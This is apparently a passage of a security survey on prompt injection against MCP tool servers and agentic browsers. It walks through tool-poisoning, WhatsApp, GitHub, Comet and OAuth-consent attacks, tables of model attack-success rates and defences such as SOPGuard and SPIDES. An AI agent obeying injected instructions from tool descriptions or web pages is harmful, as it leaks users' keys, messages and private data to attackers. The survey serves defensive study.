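- **Duplicate labels:** Each request to a remote server now names the tool both in its header and in its body. If a security filter reads the header and the server acts on the body, an attacker can put a harmless name in one and a dangerous name in the other. The maintainers' answer is that servers must reject requests in which the two disagree.
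- **Secrets in headers:** Developers can copy a tool's inputs into the header to help route requests. If they copy a password by mistake, intermediate machines may record it.
- **Long tasks:** A client can start an expensive job and disconnect, leaving the server to finish it. An attacker could repeat this until the server runs out of capacity.

They conclude that MCP increasingly leaves security decisions to developers. This fairly describes how servers now track tasks. The maintainers removed the command that listed a client's running tasks because, without sessions, they saw no safe way to show each caller only its own tasks. The conclusion fits authentication less well, since developers have always decided whether to require it.

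In *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, Dhamsania (2026) warns that servers from MCP's first year probably rely on assumptions that later versions dropped. A server built to the March 2025 rules and never updated could offer open registration and accept tokens meant for other services, even though its developer did everything the specification required at the time.

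## How text from a tool becomes an instruction

Authentication doesn't show whether the text in a message is safe to act on. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes how the host and server trust each other by default. The host relies on the server to keep its tools within their proper scope, and the server relies on the host to send vetted inputs. Both assumptions often fail. The host passes the server's text to a model that may follow it as an instruction, and the model then writes the inputs itself, influenced by everything it has read.

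### One stream of text

A model reads its whole context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hosts use special tokens to label the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results, and AI companies train their models to give some of these parts more authority than others. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and how well they work depends on that training.

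Tool descriptions pose an extra difficulty because they are meant to guide the model. An honest description may include instructions on when to use the tool, how to format a date, or which other tool suits a task better. A model that ignored all such instructions would use ordinary tools badly.

### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning is prompt injection in a tool description. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025), in which the security company Invariant Labs tested a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read a private key and a settings file on the user's machine and put their contents in an extra text field. When a user asked for a sum in the AI code editor Cursor, the agent read the files and sent them to the tool server along with the two numbers.

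Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, as MCP recommends. But its confirmation box showed only part of the input and hid the key completely, so the user approved the call without seeing everything it contained.

### A description that changes after approval

A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how a server could take over a tool that belonged to another server:

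1. The user connects an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a second server that offers a fact of the day. The second server's description is harmless, and the user approves it.
2. The next time the host starts the second server, the server supplies a new description. The client doesn't tell the user about the change.
3. The new description contains false rules for sending WhatsApp messages. They tell the model to use the attacker's phone number and to include the user's earlier chats.
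4. The user asks the agent to send a message. The agent calls the trusted WhatsApp tool and sends the chat history to the attacker.

The attack only required the fact tool's description to be in the context, where the model read it alongside the WhatsApp server's descriptions. The agent never had to call the tool. MCP's separation between servers held throughout the attack but did not prevent it. Running the malicious server in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, would not have helped either, because the server only had to supply text. The confirmation box showed an unfamiliar phone number and the word "Hi", but the stolen chats were out of view to the right.

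The researchers then repeated the attack without a malicious server. They sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after reading the message in a list of chats. This version was somewhat harder, and they had to disguise their text as the end of a message record. They suggested that models may have learned to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions.

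Microsoft (2026) gives an example of how a changed tool description could leak a company's data. A finance team approves an outside tool that checks suppliers' bank details. The tool's developer later adds a hidden instruction to its description, telling the agent to attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to each request. When an analyst asks about one supplier, the agent sends the tool the summary along with the question. No single step looks like an attack, because the analyst has permission to read the invoices and the team has approved the tool.

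### An attack through trusted tools

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes an attack on an agent that used only the official tool server for GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. The researchers created an account for a fictional user, with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, so they posted one containing instructions for an agent. They then asked Claude Opus 4 to look at the open issues. It read the malicious issue, fetched information from the private repositories, and published it in the public one, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

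Willison had warned in April 2025 that models were "extremely vulnerable to confused deputy attacks", and the GitHub agent is an example. It had permission to read the private repositories and write to the public one, and the attacker had neither permission.

Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing its server, which had worked as designed. The NSA placed more emphasis on permissions, because users gave the server access to all their repositories at once. With narrower access, the agent would have had no private data to leak, though it could still have followed the attacker's instructions within the public repository. Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, a simple form of information-flow control.

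### Demonstrations and thefts

Researchers staged both the WhatsApp and GitHub cases, though the NSA lists them among "real-world MCP security issues". Microsoft writes that attackers used techniques of this kind against a growing range of business agents in 2026, but it doesn't identify a victim or a loss.

A malicious email package called postmark-mcp copied users' emails to an attacker in 2025, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2026). The theft shows that people install hostile tool servers, but it isn't an example of tool poisoning, because the developer did it with one line of code and didn't need to mislead a model.

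Scans give a rough idea of how common suspicious descriptions are. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites an earlier study that found tool poisoning in about 5% of 83 randomly chosen servers. Scans can flag suspicious text but can't show whether anyone lost data because of it. Laboratory evidence that these attacks work is therefore much stronger than public evidence of how much harm they have done.

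### Control tones on the telephone line

Telephone companies once had the same problem with a much simpler machine. In the 1950s and 1960s, American long-distance exchanges controlled calls with audible tones sent over the same line as the callers' voices. A steady 2,600-hertz tone meant a line was idle. If a caller dialed a free number and played that tone into the phone, the distant exchange would drop the call and wait for a new one. The caller then played the tones for another number, while the billing equipment at the caller's end still recorded a free call. Hobbyists built devices called blue boxes to make the tones.

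The exchange could not distinguish the company's tones from a caller's. AT&T began to solve this in 1976 by moving the control signals to a separate data network between exchanges. Callers had no access to that network, so a tone on the voice line no longer worked as a command. The change took years because the exchanges at both ends of a line had to support it.

Databases have a similar remedy. If a program builds a database command by inserting a user's text into it, an attacker can write text that changes the command. Sending the command and the text separately prevents this, because the database then treats the text only as a value to look up.

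A telephone exchange never had to understand a conversation, so engineers could keep the conversation away from the controls. Nobody has built an equivalent for a language model that reliably separates instructions from other text. An agent reads messages so that their contents can affect what it does. It should update the calendar when a colleague writes that a meeting has moved to three o'clock, but it should not forward the calendar when a stranger writes that it should. Both messages are ordinary sentences, and the difference lies in who wrote them and what the user wants.

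A separate channel would still require trust. Signalling System No. 7, the standard that telephone companies later adopted for their control networks, largely accepted commands from any operator connected to it. By the end of 2014, researchers had shown that someone with access could locate phones and intercept calls. A similar channel for agents could keep them from treating text in a GitHub issue as a command. But tool descriptions would probably belong on the control channel because they guide the model, and a malicious server could still put harmful instructions in them.

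### Inputs that servers don't check

A tool server also receives text, because the model fills in the inputs for each call. The server may put those inputs into a database command, a web request or a command for the shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer. If an attacker's text has influenced the model, the attacker may control the inputs. If the server has no authentication, an attacker can send it inputs without going through the agent.

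One result is server-side request forgery. Suppose a company runs a tool that fetches web pages. An attacker gets the agent to request an address inside the company's network, which outsiders cannot reach. The tool server is inside the network, so it fetches the page and returns the contents. If the tool runs on a rented cloud machine, the address may belong to a service that issues the machine's passwords and keys.

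An attacker can get past a block on known private addresses by supplying a web name that points to a public address when the server checks it and to a private one when the server connects. A permitted site can also redirect the server to a private address. Syed therefore recommends that servers check the numerical address when they connect, repeat the check for every redirect, and run with limits on which machines they can contact.

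Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organizations had repaired this flaw by October 2026. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the independent researcher who wrote the draft, had found all five cases:

- **Google** had not restricted redirects or checked destination addresses in a server that connects agents to databases. The flaw had a severity score of 8.0 out of 10.
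- **JPMorgan Chase** had a documentation server with two tools that fetched pages. One checked the address against a list of permitted sites, and the other fetched any address it received.
- **Weaviate**, a database company, limited its Google module to Google's own addresses.
- **DINUM**, the French government's digital agency, fixed the server for France's public data platform.
- **Tangerang**, a city in Indonesia, fixed the same type of flaw in its own server.

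Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no shared code would make this mistake independently. The five cases support his prediction, although he was looking for the flaw and the cases don't show what share of servers have it. Akamai found related mistakes, including unchecked database queries and missing authentication, in servers for the database products Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba RDS.

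### What an audit of live servers found

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested a larger group of MCP servers. Working alone, he searched eleven public sources in four rounds during July 2026 and confirmed 640 servers on the open internet. He sent test inputs to 414 of them, observed their responses, and confirmed 68 vulnerabilities that he could report to the servers' developers.

In one case, a server inserted a search term directly into a database command. Padilla sent a term that made the search condition true for every record, and the reply was much larger than normal. In another, he asked a document server to fetch data from the address of a cloud machine's credential service. The server took 11.9 seconds to respond, compared with 0.3 seconds for an unreachable address, which indicated that it had tried to contact the service. He kept no data from either server, and both developers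 fixed the flaws.

He also found 687 tools that required no credentials and were named or described as able to run shell commands. He tested only harmless commands, so the count doesn't show how many machines he could have taken over.

Padilla reports that 91.8% of the audited servers (380 of 414) lacked OAuth. Some of these used fixed tokens or keys, so not all of them were open to everyone. In the third round, 106 of 464 servers, or about 23%, exposed tools without requiring any credential. The audit also left out servers that rejected all his test messages, which probably excluded some of the best-protected ones. Zhou and colleagues found OAuth on 30% of a much larger group, so Padilla's figure is a poor estimate for MCP servers in general.

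Of those 464 servers, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review. That is plausible, but a laptop that goes offline or a test server that shuts down on schedule would look the same. A short life also limits how long attackers can use a flaw. But the turnover makes repairs harder, since a researcher may have nobody to warn and the same faulty code can return at a new address. The servers he rated most dangerous lasted longer than average, with only 9 of 41 gone after three days.

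All the server flaws described in these studies have known remedies. A developer can send database values separately from the query, restrict web requests, and refuse unknown callers. These remedies protect the server even when an attacker controls every word the model writes.

### How often models follow injected text

The remaining defence against poisoned descriptions has mostly been the model's training, and how well that works varies widely. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models with 45 attacks in July 2026. They ran each model in up to 12 setups, mostly frameworks (ready-made code for building agents). Each agent had access to an honest tool server, a malicious one and a folder containing a planted secret. They gave it an ordinary task and recorded whether it made a call that served the attack.

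| Model | Successful attacks | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 of 529 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

Across all models, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers' own server received the planted secret in 255 tests (2.8%). This lower figure understates the danger because many of the other calls went to the malicious server's imitation tools, which recorded the request but sent nothing over the network.

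Newer models were not always safer. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.9% for Sonnet 5, but Mistral's rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much each company invested in safety training. In four of Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still carried out the instruction.

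The attacks were a fixed set drawn from published techniques, so some models may have seen similar ones in training. An attacker who adapts to a particular model can do better. Heaton's *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (2026) describes an Anthropic coding agent that had a 0.00% attack success rate in a commissioned test. One researcher then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of targeted attempts. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor based on real attack methods, records successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

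AI companies now also use adaptive attacks in training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to find weaknesses in its other models so that it could fix them before release. OpenAI needed a stronger attacker partly because its latest models had already reached top scores on the commonly used tests.

Attackers can also try more than once. The Decoder reported that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. This is a large improvement, but the same text can reach many people. At 2.0%, an attacker who made 15 attempts against each of 1,000 users would succeed against about 20.

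### What filters and pinned descriptions add

A host can check text before the model reads it. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner that looked for commands, encoded text and unusual length in tool descriptions. It caught 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine mentioned another tool for an ordinary reason, such as telling the model to use it instead. The scanner missed attacks that used another language, presented the instruction as company policy, or put it in a tool result. An attacker can also rewrite a description until it passes the scanner.

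Safeguards that run while an agent works have helped too, though not enough on their own. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, an attacker succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed even without the extra safeguards, so the agent's tools and environment made a bigger difference than the safeguards did.

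Pinning detects changes to a tool's description. When the user approves a tool, the client stores a hash of its description. If the description later produces a different hash, the client blocks the tool or asks the user again. Invariant Labs recommended this in April 2025, and it would have exposed the second description in the WhatsApp attack. It would not have stopped the number-adding tool, whose description was malicious from the start, or the GitHub issue, which arrived as a tool result. It would also have missed the malicious email package, because the attacker changed the code rather than the description. Legitimate updates trigger the same warning as malicious ones, so users may learn to approve changes without reading them.

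None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli studied scanned tool descriptions or checked whether they had changed. Attacks succeeded at almost the same rate in nine of the 12 setups, between 23.4% and 26.1%. The rate was lower for the Pydantic AI framework, at 16.6%, largely because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked attacks that imitated a legitimate tool.

The researchers sent five reports about these and related weaknesses to four organizations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that hosts should review tool calls. LangChain, the most downloaded framework in the study, replied that its library should pass on descriptions unchanged. Microsoft replied that it tells developers in the documentation for AutoGen, its agent framework, to treat MCP servers as trusted. The company deepset said users should vet outside servers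 themselves, but agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

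## Keeping one source's data away from another: the same-origin policy and agents

Web browsers have also had to handle material from parties that don't trust one another. In the mid-1990s, Netscape Navigator 2.0 introduced JavaScript, which let web pages include scripts, small programs that run in the user's browser. A user might have a bank's page open in one window and a stranger's page in another. Without some restriction, a script in the stranger's page could read the user's bank balance and send it elsewhere.

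Netscape's solution was the same-origin policy, under which a script from one origin may not read another origin's data. Ruderman's *The Same Origin Policy* dates the policy to Navigator 2.0. The first version had gaps, and *JavaScript Security in Communicator 4.x*, a Netscape guide for developers, mentions "necessary coverage fixes" in versions 2.01 and 2.02.

### What counts as the same origin

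An origin has three parts: the scheme (such as http or https), the host name, and the port, a number that identifies a service on a machine. Two pages share an origin only if all three match. Ruderman compares several addresses with `http://store.company.com/dir/page.html`:

| Address | Same origin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `http://store.company.com/dir2/other.html` | Yes | Only the path differs |
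| `https://store.company.com/secure.html` | No | Different scheme |
| `http://store.company.com:81/dir/etc.html` | No | Different port |
| `http://news.company.com/dir/other.html` | No | Different host |

The path doesn't count, so two unrelated customers with pages on the same host share an origin. The rule can also be too strict, since one company's store and news pages have different origins. Netscape therefore let pages opt out by declaring a shorter domain, such as `company.com`. Zalewski (2008), in *Browser Security Handbook, part 2*, called this exception a "security tarpit". Once a company's store and payment pages both declare the shorter domain, any other page under that domain can do the same and interfere with them. Browsers also differed on the details, and Internet Explorer ignored the port when one page tried to read another.

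### What the policy left open

Before scripts existed, pages already showed images from other sites and sent forms to them. They soon began loading scripts from other sites too. Blocking all this would have broken much of the web, so the same-origin policy mainly restricts what a script can read. It doesn't stop a page from sending a request to another site or running a script from one.

Forms allowed cross-site request forgery. When a user logs in to a bank, the bank's site gives the browser a cookie, a short text that the browser returns with each later request. A malicious page could submit a hidden form to the bank requesting a transfer, and the browser would attach the cookie. The page couldn't read the bank's reply, but the transfer could still go through. The browser was a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority for someone else. Banks and other sites responded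 by putting an unpredictable value in each genuine form and rejecting requests without it.

A script that had read private data could send it to an attacker by requesting an image from the attacker's server and including the data in the image's address.

Scripts caused the most trouble, because a script runs with the origin of the page that loads it, even if the script came from somewhere else. A shop that loads an advertiser's script gives the advertiser access to everything on the page. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into a page without the site's consent, for example by posting it in a comment that the site fails to check. In 2005, a MySpace user hid a script in his profile. The script copied itself to the profile of anyone who viewed an infected one, and it reached about a million accounts within a day.

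### Three later patches

The policy also hindered honest developers, who had no approved way to read, say, stock prices from another site. Many loaded the prices as a script instead, so anyone who tampered with the price service could take over their pages. When Zalewski wrote, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and Microsoft had incompatible proposals for letting sites grant permission, and no browser offered the W3C's version. Browsers began to adopt it in 2009, and it became a standard, Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS), in 2014. Under CORS, a script can read another site's reply only if the reply permits it. Before sending a request that is more likely to change something, the browser checks that the site permits it.

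Content Security Policy, which Firefox 4 introduced in 2011, limits the damage from cross-site scripting. A site sends the browser a list of sources its pages may load scripts from, and the browser refuses any others. It also refuses scripts written directly into the page unless the site allows them.

The third patch dealt with flaws in browsers and processors. Browsers used to handle pages from several sites in one process (a running program with its own memory), so a flaw could let one site's script read another site's data from the shared memory. In 2018 Google made Chrome on desktop computers run each site in a separate process by default, a measure called Site Isolation.

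The first two patches required action by website developers, while Site Isolation protected existing sites without changes to them. Defences for agents differ in the same way.

### Netscape's attempt to follow the data

Netscape also tried an approach much closer to what agents need. The same-origin policy stops a script from reading another site's data even if the script would do no harm with it. Data tainting, an experimental feature of Navigator 3.0, let scripts read such data but limited where they could send it. Oracle's *JavaScript Security*, a Netscape guide from 1999 that Oracle now hosts, describes how it worked:

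1. The browser marked private values, such as form entries and browsing history, with a code for the server they belonged to.
2. Anything a script derived from a marked value received the same mark. Part of a marked string, for example, was also marked.
3. If a script tried to send marked data to a different server, the browser asked the user to confirm or cancel.

A script could also leak a value without copying it. For example, it could test whether the first letter of a password was "a" and, if so, set an unmarked variable to "a", which would then hold part of the password. Navigator therefore marked the script itself once it had tested a marked value. These marks usually lasted until the user left the page, so a script that had looked at several sites' data could set off a warning whenever it sent anything.

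Tainting produced far more warnings than people expected, and Netscape left it off by default partly because it had no good way of presenting them. In the next version of JavaScript, Netscape replaced tainting with signed scripts, which let a developer with a verified identity ask the user for extra permissions, such as reading any site's pages.

### How an agent gets around the policy

Browser makers now build agents into browsers so that users can request tasks in ordinary language. An agent keeps what it reads on one page in its context and can then type it into a page from another origin. The same-origin policy does not block this, because no script on the second page has read anything from the first. The browser treats the text as if the user had copied it by hand.

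In 2025 the browser company Brave demonstrated this on Comet, an agentic browser from its competitor Perplexity. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) recounts how a user asked the agent to summarize a public page, and instructions in a comment on that page led it to open the user's email, read a one-time password and post it in reply. Brave concluded that such an agent makes the same-origin policy "effectively useless".

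Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often agents move data in this way. They built SOPBench, a benchmark made mostly of imitation websites. Ten kinds of site hold private data, including bank, email and pharmacy accounts. On the other five (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms), the agent can post or submit text. This gives 50 pairs, and each run has the same sequence:

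1. The user asks the agent to do an ordinary task that involves private data on the first site.
2. The user then gives it an ordinary task on the second site, such as replying to a comment.
3. The attacker's text on the second site tells the agent to include the private data.
4. The researchers count a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data that the attacker wanted.

The researchers tested five agentic browsers, and all of them leaked data. ChatGPT Atlas did so in 99 of 150 runs across all pairs of sites. Atlas and Comet had to be operated by hand, so the researchers tested each pair only three times on each, too few to compare sites. They tested each pair 100 times on BrowserOS, an open-source browser. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, BrowserOS leaked data to Reddit in 3% to 42% of runs, depending on the private site. When another model refined the attacker's text, the range rose to 31%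 to 73%. Leaks to Google Forms were more frequent, at 81% to 100% even with the simpler attacks, probably because the attacker controls the whole form and filling in personal details there is a normal task for an agent.

Wang and colleagues also found violations without an attacker. When they embedded a private page inside a public one and told BrowserOS to summarize the whole page in a text box, it included the private data every time. This result is weak evidence about ordinary browsing, since the user had asked for everything on the page and few real email or insurance services let other sites embed their account pages. The researchers saw no violations when the agent visited the two sites one after the other with no malicious text.

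### SOPGuard's labels

SOPGuard, the defence that Wang and colleagues added to BrowserOS, works much like Netscape's tainting. It labels everything the agent reads with the origin of the page. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard gives it the labels of the data used to write it. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses and asks the user.

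The hard part is working out which data the agent used. Netscape's software could follow a value through a script one operation at a time, but a model's output may depend on anything in its context. SOPGuard asks the model which earlier data it used. A more cautious method would give each new text the labels of everything the agent has read, but a user who had visited a bank earlier would then get a warning for every later comment on Reddit, and Netscape's users had a similar problem with warnings. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, the answers closely matched those of human annotators, scoring at least 0.955 out of 1 with up to ten origins involved. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate.

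SOPGuard cut the violation rate on SOPBench to zero. It added 2.07% to 5.79% to the running time and had no measurable effect on how many tasks the agent completed. This is a strong result, with two weaknesses:

- **The model supplies the labels.** An attacker's text can try to persuade the model that the private data came from the current page. Wang and colleagues tested such attacks, and the best ones raised the violation rate slightly but needed many more attempts.
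- **The user makes the final decision.** A transfer that the user approves doesn't count as a violation, so the zero assumes that people read the warning. The Cursor user in the number-adding attack approved a call whose confirmation box hid the stolen key.

Wang and colleagues tried five detectors for the malicious text, which would be a simpler defense, but none was reliable. One missed at most 1% of the malicious pages but wrongly flagged 6% to 44% of real, harmless pages, depending on the site. Another missed 41% to 64% of the malicious pages.

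### Limiting where the agent can go

In Chrome, Google restricts the agent to sites that the task needs. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, which are two lists of origins for each task, one read-only and one read-writable. The agent can read pages from origins on the first list, and can also click and type on those on the second. If a user wants the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site might go on the first list and a grocery shop on the second. The agent could then fill a shopping cart but couldn't open the user's email.

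A separate component that receives no web content decides which sites belong on the lists, so text on a page can't influence it directly. If a page embeds material from an origin that isn't on either list, Chrome hides it from the model. Chrome also checks web addresses the model writes, because an address can carry private data out just as an image request can. A second model, which receives only a description of each proposed action, rejects actions that don't serve the user's goal. The user still has to confirm purchases, messages and other sensitive steps.

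The first release tracked only the read-writable list. In August, Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits agents to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task" and presented this limit as an extension of Site Isolation. Websites don't have to change anything, so the measure is much easier to introduce than one that depends on them.

But the lists don't protect data within the chosen sites. If the task involves both a user's email and a public forum, the agent needs access to both, and an attacker could still post text on the forum telling the agent to share the email. Hiding embedded pages also leaves a lot of outside material visible. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, examined 1,270 real web pages and traced which script had created or changed each element, such as a heading or button. The browser's records credited 58.7% of the elements from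 outside parties to the site itself, because their scripts had written them directly into the page. Such an element looks like part of the site to Chrome's agent.

In a trial reported in *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an agent that was stopped from going directly to a news site got there through a search engine instead. The ceLLMate system checks the requests that the browser sends, because a click can mean almost anything, while a request usually has a clear meaning, such as adding a login key to an account. Each website publishes a map of its requests and what they do, so a policy can allow, for example, purchases under $50 and block the rest, however the agent reaches the checkout. This blocked the attacks in an existing benchmark and slowed the agent by 7.25% to 15%. But ceLLMate doesn't track where data came from, so an attacker can still influence a purchase of $49.

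### Why an origin is the wrong unit

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPIDES* that restoring the same-origin policy for agents is neither necessary nor sufficient for security, and they give an example to support each claim.

In the first, a user asks an agent to check whether a discount on a speaker is genuine. The agent has to copy the product's name from the deal site into a shopping search engine. This crosses origins and harms nobody, but SOPGuard prompted for approval in all 25 runs.

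In the second attack, a stranger sent the user a direct message on a social network, instructing the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard didn't ask for approval because the address and the profile were on the same site, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. The same-origin policy has always had this limit, since it treats everything on a host as belonging to one party. In an ordinary browser, the user would have had to copy the address by hand.

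Some attacks don't move any private data. Hossen put a two-sentence note on a page that an agent had to summarize. The note said that an access review was blocking the work and instructed the reader to choose the default positive option. The agent followed a link to a consent page, like the one in an OAuth login, and approved an outside app's access to the user's account. In a second version, a note led the agent to register the attacker's address to receive the account's billing events. The attack succeeded in all 73 runs across both versions and two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The consent page relies on a person clicking the button, but a login server cannot detect that an agent clicked it instead.

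Even when Haiku was told that only the user's task could authorize access, 7 of 10 consent attacks succeeded. Hossen then wrote a list of what the user's task allowed before the agent started, and had the service check each request against it. The agent sent the malicious request in all 70 runs, and the service rejected every one. The service also accepted all 73 legitimate requests in the control runs. For this to work outside a laboratory, someone has to turn each user's task into such a list correctly and deliver it to the service.

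### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control addresses both problems by tracking who wrote the data and who may read it. Dorothy Denning set out a mathematical basis for it in 1976. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which records whether its source is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists its permitted readers. A program checks both labels before each action. Anything derived from several pieces of data is only as trustworthy as the least trusted piece, and only people permitted to read every piece may read the result.

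Applied naively, this would severely limit an agent, because everything it did after reading a single untrusted web page would also be untrusted. In 2023, Willison proposed avoiding this problem with two models: a planning model that can act but never sees untrusted text, and a reading model that sees untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a document to the address in a colleague's latest email. The reading model extracts the address and stores it as a variable. The planning model then sends the document to "variable 1" without seeing the address, so instructions in the email can't change the plan. The email can still supply the wrong address, so the labels are still needed.

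CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and FIDES, from Microsoft, combine the two-model design with labels. They work best with tools that do one well-defined thing, such as sending an email. They also need labels for each tool's results, and email headers can supply some of these by identifying the sender and recipients. Web browsing is a harder fit because pages rarely have anything similar, and a click can follow a link or delete an account.

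### How SPIDES works

SPIDES adapts these ideas to browsers. The user keeps a list of trusted sites, and those sites label the elements of their pages. Everything on any other site counts as untrusted and public.

A shop's page for a pair of earphones might contain the product's name and price, written by the shop, along with a customer's review and the user's saved payment card. The agent sees the name and price, but SPIDES replaces the review and the card number with variables. The agent can send the review to the reading model for a summary, which also stays hidden from the agent. It can also open a variable, but doing so restricts its context. If it opens the review, its whole context becomes untrusted. If it opens the card number, only the user and the shop may read its context. If *R* is the set of sites and people who may read the context and *V* is the set who may read the variable,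 the new set is *R* ∩ *V*. The restrictions can only grow during a task.

SPIDES then applies fixed rules to each action and asks the user if an action breaks them:

| Action | When the agent may proceed without approval |
|---|---|
| Reading a page | Always |
| Clicking, submitting or navigating on a trusted site | If no untrusted text has influenced the agent or the action |
| Typing without submitting, or any action on an untrusted site | If no untrusted text has influenced it, or if the site may read the data |
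| Running code in the page | Never |

In the social network attack, once the agent reads the stranger's message, its context becomes untrusted. The agent may still type the email address into the profile, because the network is a permitted reader, but it can't click "Save changes" without approval. SPIDES blocked the attack in all 25 runs.

The third rule means that SPIDES doesn't prevent every leak. If the agent has read nothing untrusted, it may send private data to any site, on the assumption that the user wants it to. The rules stop an attacker from causing a leak, but the model can still leak data by mistake.

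### Testing against a worst-case attacker

Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed network of 28 imitation websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed that an attacker's instructions always work, so in 50 of the attacks, once the malicious text reached the acting model, they replaced its next actions with the attacker's. The other six attacks planted false data instead of instructions, and in those the researchers did not override the model's actions. The test therefore mostly measures the defence around the model rather than the model's safety training.

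SPIDES stopped every attack. With SOPGuard, between 53.2% and 73.2% succeeded, depending on the model. The table combines the results of five repetitions:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SOPGuard | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, SOPGuard | Successful attacks, SPIDES |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 93.2% | 86.1% | 95.7% | 57.9% | 0% |
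| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 85.7% | 77.1% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 58.2% | 67.1% | 57.5% | 53.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 65.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.1% | 92.5% | 73.2% | 0% |

With SPIDES, the task completion rates of the two GPT models and Sonnet fell by 5 to 11 percentage points. Opus 5.5's rate rose, partly because SPIDES hid passwords from the model, and Anthropic's safety filters had blocked some responses when the model could see them. SPIDES also interrupted the user for approval more often, an average of 1.84 times per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. It roughly doubled the cost of running the agent.

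The comparison is somewhat unfair to SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues designed only to stop data from crossing origins. Of the 56 attacks, 26 stayed within one origin, and half of the total aimed at an unauthorized action rather than a leak. Zverev and colleagues also extended an earlier defence, Untrusted Content Masking, to keep more of its output hidden. Like SPIDES, their version stopped every attack, but it completed fewer tasks than SPIDES on all five models.

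The zero result also depends on correct labels, which the researchers wrote themselves for every element on the trusted sites. Iqbal cites earlier tests of Untrusted Content Masking in which one mislabelled element raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%.

### Who has to label the pages

For SPIDES to work on the real web, the operators of trusted sites have to label their pages, because only they reliably know which text came from customers and which data is private. Zverev and colleagues consider this a modest burden and compare the labels to the information many sites already provide for screen readers.

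Iqbal doubts that sites will do it, because they have been slow to adopt even established measures such as Content Security Policy and often adopt them incompletely. Operators also don't always know what is on their own pages. Third parties appear on 92% of web pages, and their scripts can add text after the page loads.

Missing labels are especially risky because SPIDES treats any unlabelled element on a trusted site as trusted and public. If a shop is on the user's list but has never labelled its reviews, the agent reads a malicious review as if the shop had written it. This is another case of trusting inputs by default. The opposite default would be safer, but it would make a trusted site with no labels no more useful to the agent than an untrusted one, and users would constantly be asked for approval. The stricter default might give sites more reason to add labels, since agents would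 work badly on their pages until they did.

Iqbal's own system, INTACT, needs no labels from websites. It records which script created each element and shows the model one element at a time, so that text in an advertisement can't influence a decision about the checkout button. On 1,091 real pages, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planning stage, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary agent. The attacks that got past INTACT's planning stage could at most produce a request for the user's consent. INTACT disrupted 3.7% of tasks. But it treats whatever the site's own server delivers as trusted, which can include a stranger's review, so it can't fully replace labels from the operator.

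### What an origin would be for tool servers

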